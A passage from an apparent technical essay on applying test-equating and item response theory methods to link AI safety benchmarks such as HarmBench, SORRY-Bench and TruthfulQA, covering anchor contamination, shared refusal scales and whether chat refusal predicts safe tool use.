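F(e(X) | θ) = G(Y | θ) for every θ

Here e(X) is a score on test X converted to the scale of test Y, F is the distribution of converted scores, and G is the distribution of scores on Y. For test-takers at the same latent position, F and G must match in full, not just on average.

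Unequal reliability breaks this condition. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores above 0, and the model's true position is −0.5. The model would pass by luck 0.6% of the time on a test with a standard error of 0.2, and 20% of the time on a test with a standard error of 0.6. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats the old advice that test-takers who expect to do badly should choose the less reliable test, and a developer with a weak model has the same incentive.

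Lord concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody can equate observed scores on tests of different difficulty. An easy test measures strong test-takers poorly because most of them score near the maximum, so the two tests can't be equally reliable for everyone. Testing programmes treat the requirements as goals and equate tests that come close.

Population invariance means that the conversion doesn't depend on which group of test-takers the analyst used to calculate it. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far a link departs from this. One of them, for a score of x, is

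RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

where e(x) is the conversion for everyone, e_g(x) is the conversion for group g, w_g is that group's share of the test-takers, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on test Y. Suppose a score converts to 1.7 overall, but to 1.9 using only one developer's models and 1.5 using only another's. If the groups are equally large and σ_Y is 1, the RMSD is 0.2. Someone who wanted to show that a model was no worse by more than 0.2 units could get a different answer depending on which models had set the conversion.

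Differences in content can cause such a failure. The SAT and ACT are American university entrance tests, and Moses reports that the conversion between one pair of their combined scores differs between women and men. The main reason is that mathematics made up half of the SAT score but only a quarter of the ACT score. Two safety benchmarks with different shares of fraud and weapons prompts could have the same problem if models from different developers have different strengths.

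### Weaker kinds of link

*Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) distinguishes five types of link. The table follows the National Research Council's definitions, which draw on Linn and on *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992).

| Type of link | Relationship between the tests | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Same specifications, difficulty, reliability and conditions | Using either score for any purpose |
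| Calibration | Same trait, but different length, difficulty or reliability | Comparing positions, each with its own margin of error |
| Projection (Linn's "prediction") | Possibly different traits, but the same people took both | Predicting one score from the other |
| Statistical moderation | Different specifications and different groups | Very general comparisons, made by matching score distributions |
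| Social moderation | Different specifications and different groups | Very general comparisons, made by expert judgement |

"Calibration" also means estimating the difficulty and discrimination of items, so Moses avoids using it for a type of link. He adds another type, concordance, which aligns scores from similar but not identical tests, such as the SAT and ACT.

Aligning two scales is different from predicting one score from another. The linear versions are

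alignment: y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

projection: y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each test, and ρ is the correlation between them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, for example, had a correlation of 0.89 in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Alignment would match a model two standard deviations above average on HarmBench with the same standing on SORRY-Bench. Projection would predict 1.78 standard deviations on SORRY-Bench, and projecting that score back would give 1.58 on HarmBench. Projection is not symmetric, so it can't be used for equating.

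The correlation, ρ, also determines how accurately one test's score predicts the other's. Projection reduces the typical prediction error by a fraction 1 − √(1 − ρ²), compared with guessing the average for every model. Moses cites a rule that a concordance needs a correlation of at least 0.866, the point at which this reduction reaches 50%. For an aligned score used as a prediction, the reduction is 1 − √(2(1 − ρ)). This is negative when ρ is below 0.5, which means the aligned score predicts worse than guessing the average.

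### Why American schools did not get a common scale

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested linking existing tests instead. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could link existing commercial and state tests to one another and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of achievement. The Council's 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, concluded that this was not feasible, and that linking fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar in content, format, margin of error and use.

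The difficulty in linking tests was justifying the conclusions people would draw from the converted scores, not calculating the links. A formula could convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the results would not measure a student's ability in mathematics.

Earlier studies had found that links worked better for averages than for individuals. A link between North Carolina's tests and NAEP predicted statewide results with modest error, but it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four states, the 95% interval for an individual student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide.

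Links also went out of date. In the 1970s, the Anchor Test Study tested about 200,000 students in one phase and linked eight reading tests, but the tests had changed by the time the results came out. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores later rose more on the state tests than on NAEP, which the Council attributed to teaching that increasingly matched the state tests. A link made before that change would overestimate how well later students would do on NAEP. The same could happen to a link between two safety benchmarks if developers train their models on only one.

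A proposal to let California's school districts choose among linked tests raised another concern. Schools could earn money for high scores, and districts might pick the test that best fitted their curriculum. The state eventually chose a single test. AI developers who can choose which safety benchmark results to publish are in a similar position to those districts.

Not everyone accepts the Council's conclusion. *Most Measures are Still Uncommon* (2018) describes how Australia links different statewide assessments and argues that, in a scenario from India, such a link is better than none. Dorans (2020) restated the 1999 conclusions in *Uncommon Measures Revisited* in response to the continued spread of linking studies.

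A rough link between two tests may be enough to compare the averages of two large groups. Comparing two language models is more like comparing two students, which requires a closer link. More prompts would reduce the random error in each model's score, but a model that does unusually well on one benchmark would still get a misleading score when its result is converted to the other benchmark's scale.

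### Four ways to collect the data

The simplest design is to give both tests to the same group. With people this is expensive, and tiredness or practice can affect the second test. Language models don't get tired, and a tester can start a new conversation for every prompt so nothing carries over. Running the same models on both benchmarks is therefore often the best option.

A second design randomly splits the test-takers into two groups and gives each group a different test. This works well with thousands of students but poorly with few models. If 192 models were split in half, chance differences between the halves would give the link a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. If all 192 took both tests and their scores on the two correlated at 0.89, the standard error would be about 0.03.

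When the groups of models can't take both tests, common items can link the tests. Each laboratory tests its own models on its own prompts, plus a set of anchor prompts that both laboratories use. This suits comparisons over time, since a developer may have withdrawn the older models. The risk is that newer models have trained on the anchor prompts.

Two tests can also be linked through common test-takers. The laboratories use different prompts, but a few models take both tests and serve as anchors. These models must stay the same, so a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is a more reliable anchor than a commercial service that may change without notice. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build scales for five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They split each benchmark into parts of at least 100 items, calibrated the parts separately,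 and joined them through more than 3,000 models that had answered every item. This was much easier than linking two benchmarks by different makers, because the parts came from the same benchmark.

### Mean-sigma linking

Separate calibrations of the same items should differ only in their zero and unit. If the two-parameter model holds and the anchors work the same way in both groups, each anchor's difficulties on tests X and Y satisfy

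b_X = A·b_Y + B

Taking the standard deviation of both sides removes B, and taking the mean then gives B:

A = sd(b_X) / sd(b_Y)

B = mean(b_X) − A·mean(b_Y)

Mean-sigma linking converts a language model's position θ to Aθ + B, converts an item's difficulty the same way, and divides the item's discrimination by A. Under the Rasch model, A is 1, so only B is needed. If the same language models took both tests, the analyst can calculate A and B from their positions instead of from item difficulties.

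Suppose four anchors have the following difficulties.

| Anchor | Difficulty on X | Difficulty on Y | Difficulty on Y after training on anchor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Before the training, the standard deviations are 1.118 and 0.894, so A, their ratio, is 1.25. The means are 0.5 and 0.2, so B is 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. A language model at 1.2 on Y is therefore at 1.25 × 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.75 on X. An item on Y with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5 moves to a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1.2. The model has a 57% chance of responding safely to this item on either scale.

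Suppose that the models used to calibrate Y had trained on the fourth anchor, so its difficulty on Y is only 0.2. The standard deviation on Y falls to 0.592 and the mean to −0.1. A rises to 1.89 and B to 0.69, which puts the language model at 1.2 on Y at about 2.96 on X. One bad anchor has raised the model's position by 1.2 units, even though its responses haven't changed. A rival at 2.4 on X would look safer than this model with the sound link, but the faulty link reverses their order.

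The error varies by model. A language model at −1 on Y would move down to −1.2. The faulty link stretches the scale, which exaggerates the differences between the models tested on Y.

### Matching whole curves

Mean-sigma linking uses only the difficulties. Two methods from the early 1980s use the full item curves. Tomokichi Haebara's method chooses the A and B that minimize

H = ∫ Σⱼ [Pⱼ(θ) − Pⱼ*(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

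Here Pⱼ is the curve of anchor *j* on X, Pⱼ* is its curve on Y after conversion to the scale of X, and w(θ) sets how much each part of the scale counts. Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord's method adds up the curves before comparing them:

S = ∫ [Σⱼ Pⱼ(θ) − Σⱼ Pⱼ*(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

Stocking and Lord's method matches the expected number of safe responses on the anchors as a whole. If a conversion makes one anchor look half a unit too hard and another of similar difficulty half a unit too easy, the errors mostly cancel out under this method, whereas Haebara's method counts both in full.

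In the example with the faulty anchor, suppose all four anchors have a discrimination of 1 on X and 1.25 on Y, and every part of the scale counts equally. Haebara's method then puts the language model at roughly 2.3 instead of 2.96. The error is smaller because the discriminations still imply that A is 1.25, but the result is half a unit too high.

Replacing the squared differences with absolute ones would fix this example. A single large discrepancy then has less influence, and the three sound anchors, which agree exactly, keep the language model at 1.75. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth version of this idea to link quarterly calibrations of the Duolingo English Test, and also gives more weight to anchors with more responses. Such methods work when a minority of anchors are faulty. If training had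 made all four anchors 0.8 units easier on Y, they would still agree exactly, and every method would place the language model one unit too high.

### Choosing and checking anchors

Moses recommends that anchors resemble the whole test in content and difficulty, as do Cook and Eignor. A common rule is to use at least 20 anchors or 20% of the test. HarmBench has 400 items, so 20% would be 80 prompts. These should cover each kind of harm in about the same proportions as the full benchmark, or a model's strength on one kind could distort the link.

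The tester also has to look for anchors that have changed, for example with tests for differential item functioning. Jewsbury and colleagues use a simpler check. They fit a provisional mean-sigma link, remove the 10% of anchors farthest from it, and refit, up to five times.

A faulty anchor can make a sound one look faulty too. In the example, the faulty link misses the fourth anchor's difficulty on X by 0.93 units and the third anchor's by 0.82. Removing the fourth anchor restores the language model's correct position of 1.75, and the remaining anchors fit perfectly. Removing the third instead would move the model to 4.17. With only four anchors, a little random error could lead the analyst to remove the wrong one.

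Analysts should repeat the link, leaving out one anchor at a time, and publish how much the results change. They should also check why an anchor changed. If its text has appeared online and newer models pass it much more often than they pass similar private prompts, training is a likely cause and a good reason to drop the anchor. Dropping anchors only because they don't fit can make a poor link look precise.

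Linking a new test to several older ones gives a further check. According to Moses, each new version of the SAT from 1994 to 2016 was linked to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to notice.

### How uncertain a link is

Even sound anchors give only estimates of A and B. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of B is roughly the standard deviation of the anchors' differences in difficulty divided by the square root of the number of anchors. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 with four anchors and 0.1 with 25.

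This error shifts every model tested on Y by the same amount, so it has no effect on comparisons among them. It matters when one model took X and the other took Y. Suppose each model's position has a standard error of 0.1 and the link has one of 0.25. If the errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard error of

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.29

A gap of 0.4 units is then only 1.4 standard errors. Someone who ignored the linking error would calculate 2.8 and conclude that the models clearly differ. Giving both models more prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from the anchors.

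An error in A matters most for models far from the anchors. The conversion can be written as

θ_X = mean(b_X) + A(θ_Y − mean(b_Y))

If A is 10% too high in the original example, a language model at 1.2 on Y ends up 0.125 units too high on X, and one at 4.2 ends up 0.5 units too high. The safest models usually lie far above most of the items, so their converted positions are the least certain.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same responses determine the item values and the link. Jewsbury and colleagues deal with this by calculating a separate link for each of 200 plausible sets of item values and applying it to that set. The spread of the converted values then includes the uncertainty of the link. To check the method, they compared four linked quarterly calibrations with one analysis of all the data, and the two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.998. Each quarter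 included hundreds of thousands of test-takers, so a link based on a few dozen language models would be much less precise.

Errors also build up when each new test is linked only to the previous one. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.25 each have a combined standard error of 0.5.

### Which safety benchmarks could be linked

The table applies the requirements for equating to two pairs of benchmarks. The correlations come from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data.

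| Requirement | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | HarmBench and TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Nearly: both test refusal, with a correlation of 0.89 | No: the refusal and truthfulness factors have a correlation of 0.01 |
| Same conditions | Achievable with one judge and one system prompt | Only partly, because the scoring rules must differ |
| High and equal reliability | Plausible, with 400 and 440 items, but needs checking for very safe models | Needs checking, but would not make the traits the same |
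| Symmetry | Yes, if the scores are aligned | Yes, if the scores are aligned, but the result has no clear meaning |
| Equity | Doubtful, because the benchmarks cover different mixes of harm | No: a cautious but inaccurate model would do better on HarmBench |
| Population invariance | Untested across developers | Very unlikely |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could support a concordance. Their correlation is just above 0.866, and projection would reduce the typical prediction error by 54%. That is enough to estimate roughly where a model would fall on the other benchmark, but not to say that a model tested only on HarmBench is as safe as one tested only on SORRY-Bench, unless the margin were wide.

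Two sets of harmful requests could be equated if they were designed for it. A tester could randomly assign five of SORRY-Bench's ten prompts per category to one form and the other five to a second, then use the same judge, system prompt and number of attempts for both. The forms would have the same specifications and similar reliability, and any remaining difference in difficulty would be small enough to adjust for. The tester would still need to calculate the conversion between the forms' scores separately for several developers' models, to check that it is the same for each developer.

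No useful link is possible between HarmBench and TruthfulQA. If the benchmarks were as weakly related as the two factors, projection would predict a nearly average truthfulness score for every model, and using aligned scores as predictions would be about 41% worse than guessing the average. A tester can still report that a model is in the top tenth of a reference panel for refusal and in the middle for truthfulness. These are ranks on separate scales, so being in the top tenth on both would not mean that a model is as truthful as it is strict.

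HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both correlate negatively with the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard, from −0.67 to −0.77. A projection based on these correlations would reduce the prediction error by 26% to 36%. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance in a different group of 21 models, so a formula fitted to one group could fail in another. Testing a model on both benchmarks would take less work and need no link.

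## Attempts to build a shared scale for language models

Safety benchmarks that different teams built separately are hard to link afterwards. The alternative is to build one scale first and add new models and prompts to it over time. Several groups have tried this, mostly for capability. Some keep the scale consistent by using a fixed panel of models, some by using a fixed set of items, and others by using many models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

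### Nine models and four scales

Wang and colleagues have made the most complete attempt that covers safety. Their system has four separate Rasch scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back). It placed Falcon far above the reference panel on refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues leave combining the four scales to future work.

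The panel has nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters: three from the Qwen family, three from Gemma, two from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. For each scale, the team wrote 500 candidate items and planned 40 responses per model to each item, for a total of 180,000 responses. A first round of 14 responses let them drop uninformative items early.

They kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, and the items they kept became the anchors. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average pass rate of 89% looks reasonable, but the item's difficulty could be almost anywhere between the ninth model and the others.

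Wang and colleagues tested the scale's stability by removing one panel model at a time, recalculating the difficulties from the other eight, and using those difficulties to place the removed model.

| Scale | Anchors | Range of the panel | Median shift in an item's difficulty | Largest shift in a removed model's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | −0.76 to +1.05 | 0.115 | 0.034 |
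| Over-refusal | 299 | −1.27 to +0.81 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Following constraints | 183 | −1.25 to +0.96 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 416 | −2.44 to +2.18 | 0.091 | 0.082 |

Even the largest shift in position, 0.082 units, changes a 50% chance of passing by only about two percentage points. The difficulty of individual items was much less stable. Depending on the scale, 5% of shifts exceeded 0.34 to 0.52 units, and the largest were above 10. Most of these errors cancel out when a model answers hundreds of items, but they matter more in a short test.

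The team also simulated data in which the Rasch model was exactly true. The median shifts in the real data were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in the simulations, so the Rasch model doesn't fully describe how these language models respond. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the scale would hold for a different panel. Removing one Qwen model leaves two others that may behave alike. Removing all three at once would be a harder test, and would more directly address whether the scale works equally well for models from different developers.

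### Models outside the panel's range

Wang and colleagues then placed five models from families not in the panel. Three of the five were above the panel's range for refusing harmful requests, although none had more than 14 billion parameters.

They placed each model twice, once with all the anchors and once with an adaptive test that starts with five items and adds at most 50 more. For models inside the panel's range, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 units, depending on the scale, which is about as large as a margin of 0.2 units. For models outside the range, the average difference was 0.74 units for refusing harmful requests, 0.71 for sycophancy, 0.38 for over-refusal and 0.09 for following constraints.

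Some individual errors were larger than these averages. On the sycophancy scale, the short test placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78 and Falcon at 2.40, while the full set of anchors placed them at 3.13 and 2.47. The short test reversed their order. It also placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus inside the panel's range, so a reader could not tell from the final estimate that the model was outside that range.

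When a model falls outside the range, the system looks for about 50 new items that this model passes roughly half the time. Attaching them to the scale takes three steps:

1. Each panel model responds to each new item 40 times, for about 18,000 responses in total.
2. The analyst holds the panel models' positions fixed and estimates each new item's difficulty from the panel's responses alone.
3. The analyst holds all the difficulties fixed and estimates the new model's position from its responses to the old and new items together.

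The second step is needed because the new model's responses can't show whether the model is strong or the items are easy. Wang and colleagues completed the procedure in six cases. The model's position moved by 0.07 units or less in three, and by 0.17, 0.32 and 0.38 in the others.

The reported standard errors after this step are about 0.02 to 0.03, but they are calculated as if the new difficulties were known. For a model far above the panel, those difficulties depend heavily on the assumption that all items discriminate equally. Suppose every panel model is at 0, and a new item has a true difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2. The panel would pass it 1.8% of the time, and the Rasch model would estimate its difficulty as 4. A new model that passes half of such items would appear to be at 4, when it is really at 2.

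Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also tried the two-parameter model, but it predicted held-out responses worse than the Rasch model on all four scales. Their nine models provide too little information to estimate hundreds of discriminations. The result therefore supports the Rasch model as a practical choice for a small panel, but it is weak evidence that the discriminations are equal.

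### Linking through thousands of models

ATLAS, the adaptive testing system of Li and colleagues, uses far more models, between 3,467 and 4,680 to calibrate each of five benchmarks from a public leaderboard. To reduce computation, the team split HellaSwag, a test of common sense, into 50 parts and TruthfulQA into six, and calibrated each part separately. Every model had answered every part, so the team could use the models to link the parts.

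If the models' positions average 0 on one part and 0.3 on another, and have the same spread on both, subtracting 0.3 from the positions on the second part puts them on the first part's scale.

ATLAS doesn't put TruthfulQA on the same scale as the other four benchmarks. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same method could put two safety benchmarks on one scale when they use different judges and cover different mixes of harm.

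Two of its tests are more relevant to a safety scale, because they check whether item values still hold for models that were not used to calibrate them. Both used ARC, a benchmark of science questions. In one, Li and colleagues left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration. The typical error in predicting a model's accuracy rose from a little over 3 percentage points to about 4.5. In the other, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in position rose from 0.084 to 0.126 units.

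Those losses are modest, but each error is the difference between the estimate from a short test and the estimate from the full set of items, under the same calibration. If training on the items had made them easier for newer models, both estimates would be too high and the comparison would not show the inflation.

### Adding benchmarks without moving the scale

Recalibrating everything whenever a new benchmark is added changes the positions of models tested years ago. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Growing Pains* with fixed-parameter calibration, a standard method in educational testing. They calibrate the first benchmark, choose representative items from it as anchors, and freeze the anchors' values. When a second benchmark is added, they estimate only the values of its items, then choose and freeze anchors from it too. A new model answers only the anchors, and the fitted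 model predicts its scores on the full benchmarks.

They tested this on two collections, one of 395 models and six benchmarks, and the other of 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large knowledge test. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted scores were off by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. On the first collection, the predicted ranking correlated at 0.94 with the true ranking, the same as when they recalibrated everything. Averaging 100 random items gave 0.91.

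An error of 2 to 3 points is small when models' scores are tens of points apart. On a safety test where good models fail on 2% of prompts, it would be as large as the failure rate. The error might shrink for scores near the maximum, but someone would have to measure it there before using the method to support a one-point margin.

Habba and colleagues use several latent positions per model, so the method doesn't require a single trait. On the six benchmarks, 25 reference models were too few for stable predictions, and the results became reliable only at about 100. Choosing anchors only for high discrimination also made predictions much worse, because those anchors covered a narrow part of the scale.

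### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that joins many capability benchmarks, even though no model has taken all of them. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). The method treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats an item:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch fixed the scale's zero and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

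A safety index could also use models tested on more than one benchmark to connect the benchmarks, provided that testers used the same system prompts, safeguards and judges. However, the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with a single trait fits safety poorly. Scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively, so a higher position on a single scale cannot raise the expected score on both. An index that included both would have to make one curve nearly flat or fit it badly, and a model's position would depend on which of the two benchmarks its developer had reported.

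Selective reporting can also bias any index built from published scores. Suppose a model is tested on two equally relevant benchmarks, each of which estimates its position with an independent error of 0.5 units. If the developer publishes only the better result, the model's expected position rises by about 0.28 units. Capability indexes have the same problem, but outsiders can often rerun a capability benchmark, whereas a safety result may depend on a private judge or on access to the model without safeguards.

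### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware and software, takes a simpler approach with AILuminate. It released version 1.0 in December 2024 (Ghosh and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). This version tests 12 categories of hazard and gives each system one of five grades. In 2025, MLCommons added French prompts and a preliminary jailbreak benchmark.

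Four of the grades depend on how often the system gives an unacceptable response compared with a reference system made from open-weight models. The table adds the distances these ratios would represent on a Rasch scale.

| Grade | Failure rate | Distance from the reference on a Rasch scale |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% | depends on the prompts |
| Very good | less than half the reference's | more than 0.69 above |
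| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's | 0.69 above to 0.41 below |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's | 0.41 to 1.10 below |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference's | more than 1.10 below |

The distances are the logarithms of the ratios. The Rasch model keeps the ratio of two systems' odds of failure constant across items, and when failures are rare, the ratio of their failure rates is almost the same. A grade based on ratios, unlike one based on percentage-point differences, would therefore still hold if the prompts changed, as long as one trait governed the responses, all items discriminated equally, and failures stayed rare.

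The grades are too coarse to show that two systems are equally safe. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, systems that fail on 1.1% and 2.9% both get "Good", although the second fails more than two and a half times as often. A system that fails on 3.1% gets "Fair", although its failure rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher than the second system's.

The reference also has to stay the same. If MLCommons replaced it with one that failed half as often, a system that had matched the old reference would drop from "Good" to "Fair" even though the system itself had not changed. The top grade avoids this by using an absolute limit, but it then depends on how difficult the prompts are.

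### Few models, many items

AI benchmarks often have many more items than language models to test, while most tests for people have more test takers than items. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues in July 2026 showed that having few language models can make the results unreliable. They covered 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks, with three item response models and four fitting methods. Switching to the classical methods isn't always an option, because they sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks.

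Adding items doesn't make up for having few models when estimating the items' difficulties and discriminations. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items but not models improved the estimates of the models' positions but did little for those of the items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark with 24 models, where each item's difficulty and discrimination have to be estimated from only 24 pass-or-fail results. The discrimination estimates are especially unstable, so the fit relies on prior assumptions to keep them within a reasonable range.

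Repeating each prompt helps only up to a point. Suppose an item's difficulty varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, for reasons that have nothing to do with their overall position. With M models and N responses from each, the standard error of the item's average difficulty is at best about

√(τ²/M + 4/(MN))

when the discrimination is 1 and the models pass about half the time. The table takes τ as 0.5.

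| Models | Responses per model | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 360 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.17 |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues collected 40 responses per item from each of nine models. These responses measure the nine models precisely, but they can't show how a tenth model would behave. For each item, collecting 10 responses from each of 36 models would help more than collecting 400 from each of the same nine.

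The extra models also have to be different from one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that item difficulties from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992. Yet the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of family and size. Both groups probably contained close relatives of the same models, so the correlation doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family.

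### Predicting difficulty from the text

Predicting an item's difficulty before any model has answered it can reduce the number of responses needed. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) train a program to do this from the text of the question. They train a second program to write questions of a requested difficulty, so that an adaptive test doesn't run out of suitable ones.

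Jewsbury and colleagues explain that the Duolingo English Test starts with a difficulty predicted from a new item's features and gives that prediction less weight as responses arrive. With 24 single responses, the standard error from the responses alone is about 0.41 at best. If the prediction has a standard error of 1, it then gets a seventh of the weight. When the responses add almost no information, the estimate stays close to the prediction.

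For safety prompts, many predictions could be wrong in the same direction. The program learns from earlier models' responses which prompts are difficult. If developers then train their models to recognize one kind of disguised request, all prompts of that kind become easier while their text stays the same. The program would still rate them as difficult, so every model with the new training would be placed too high on the scale. Testers could use predictions to decide which prompts to try first, but they would need new responses to set the scale.

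### Keeping a scale in working order

Once developers have trained on an anchor, its frozen difficulty is too high for their models. This can also distort the results of models that never saw it. Suppose a test has 100 anchors, all with a difficulty of 1, and its maintainer adds new models to the panel. The models' true level is 1, but they have trained on 20 of the anchors and pass those 95% of the time, so they appear to be at about 1.36. They pass half of a batch of new items, so the maintainer sets the new items' difficulty at 1.36 instead of 1. A later model that is also at 1 but never trained on the anchors will pass half of the new items and appear to be at 1.36 on them.

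A panel of downloaded models that are older than the anchors can't have trained on them. Keeping the prompts private helps keep the models under test from training on them too, and AILuminate uses hidden prompts for its official results. This protection is weaker for commercial models, since the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. An adaptive test limits each item's exposure by giving different models different items. In ATLAS, which picks each item at random from the five most informative, the average item went to fewer than 12% of the models.

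No provider can withdraw Wang and colleagues' panel models from people who have downloaded them. But three of the four scales, including both refusal scales, use a commercial language model as the judge. If the provider withdraws or changes the judge, the scoring rule changes and the old difficulties may no longer apply. A maintainer who has stored the panel's responses can score them with both the old and new judges, but only while the old one is still available. If the verdicts differ, the maintainer can recalculate the difficulties.

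New models that exceed the range require new panel members as well as harder items, since a panel can't rank items that all its members fail. If the maintainer adds safer models while the old panel still overlaps with them, the shared items can link the two ends of the scale. If there is a gap between the old and new models, the link would again depend on the assumed shape of the curves.

Jewsbury and colleagues relink the scale of Duolingo's test every quarter instead of fixing the anchors permanently. Individual anchors may therefore change, as long as they hold steady as a group. However, the method assumes that the test-takers differ each quarter, whereas a panel of language models would stay the same. Treating the panel's responses as new evidence each time would make the difficulty estimates look more certain than they are.

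### What a shared safety scale would have to publish

A position such as "1.4 on the refusal scale" is of little use without the information needed to check it. The table lists the information a maintainer would have to release.

| What to publish | What others could check with it |
|---|---|
| Every panel model's score on every anchor, from each repeated attempt | Whether the same data give the same scale, or need more than one |
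| Exact versions of the models and judge, with system prompts and settings | Whether the panel still gives the same results |
| Each item's difficulty and discrimination with standard errors, and how the zero and unit were set | What a gap between two models means on particular prompts |
| Models' positions recalculated without each developer's models | Whether the order depends on who was in the panel |
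| The range the panel covers, and how many anchors lie near each position | Whether a model's position is measured or extrapolated |
| Every anchor added or retired, with the reason and the linking error | Whether this year's 1.4 means the same as last year's |

Reports should show a model's position for refusing harmful requests beside its position for answering harmless ones. Any claim that two models are equally safe should also include the uncertainty in the item difficulties and the link, which the standard errors in Wang and colleagues' tables leave out.

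Publishing the text of the anchors would reveal the test to developers. A maintainer could instead publish scores under item numbers, let independent auditors see the prompts, and release each anchor's text after retiring it. Some texts and responses would still have to stay private, because a successful answer to a request about weapons is dangerous even after the item is retired.

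## Whether a place on the scale predicts harm in use

A scale can have well-estimated items, sound links and a stable reference panel, and still poorly predict how much harm a language model will cause. Psychologists call a test's ability to predict something outside itself predictive validity. A safety scale might predict a model's answers to more items of the same kind, its results on other tests, or its behaviour with real users. The evidence is strongest for predicting answers to similar items and weakest for predicting behaviour with real users.

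### From some answers to others

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested prediction within a benchmark using 20 random splits of their models, each time calibrating items on three quarters of the models and applying the results to the rest. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a new model's full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues' fit and BenchMIRT also predicted held-out responses well.

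These results show that answers within a benchmark are consistent, but not that the benchmark measures safety. Ten items could also predict a model's score on a test that counted the words in each response, because some models always write more than others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues went further and predicted results on benchmarks their classifier had not seen, although adding propensities improved those predictions only slightly.

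### From chat to action

A harder test is whether models that refuse a harmful request in a chat also refuse to carry it out when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version and two versions that gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required authorization. The table shows the results for the tool version without added pressure.

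| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

Llama and Qwen look equally safe in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls almost twice as often as Llama when given tools. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls was −0.1, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate.

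The tool versions also told the model which tool to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Command R's rate is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

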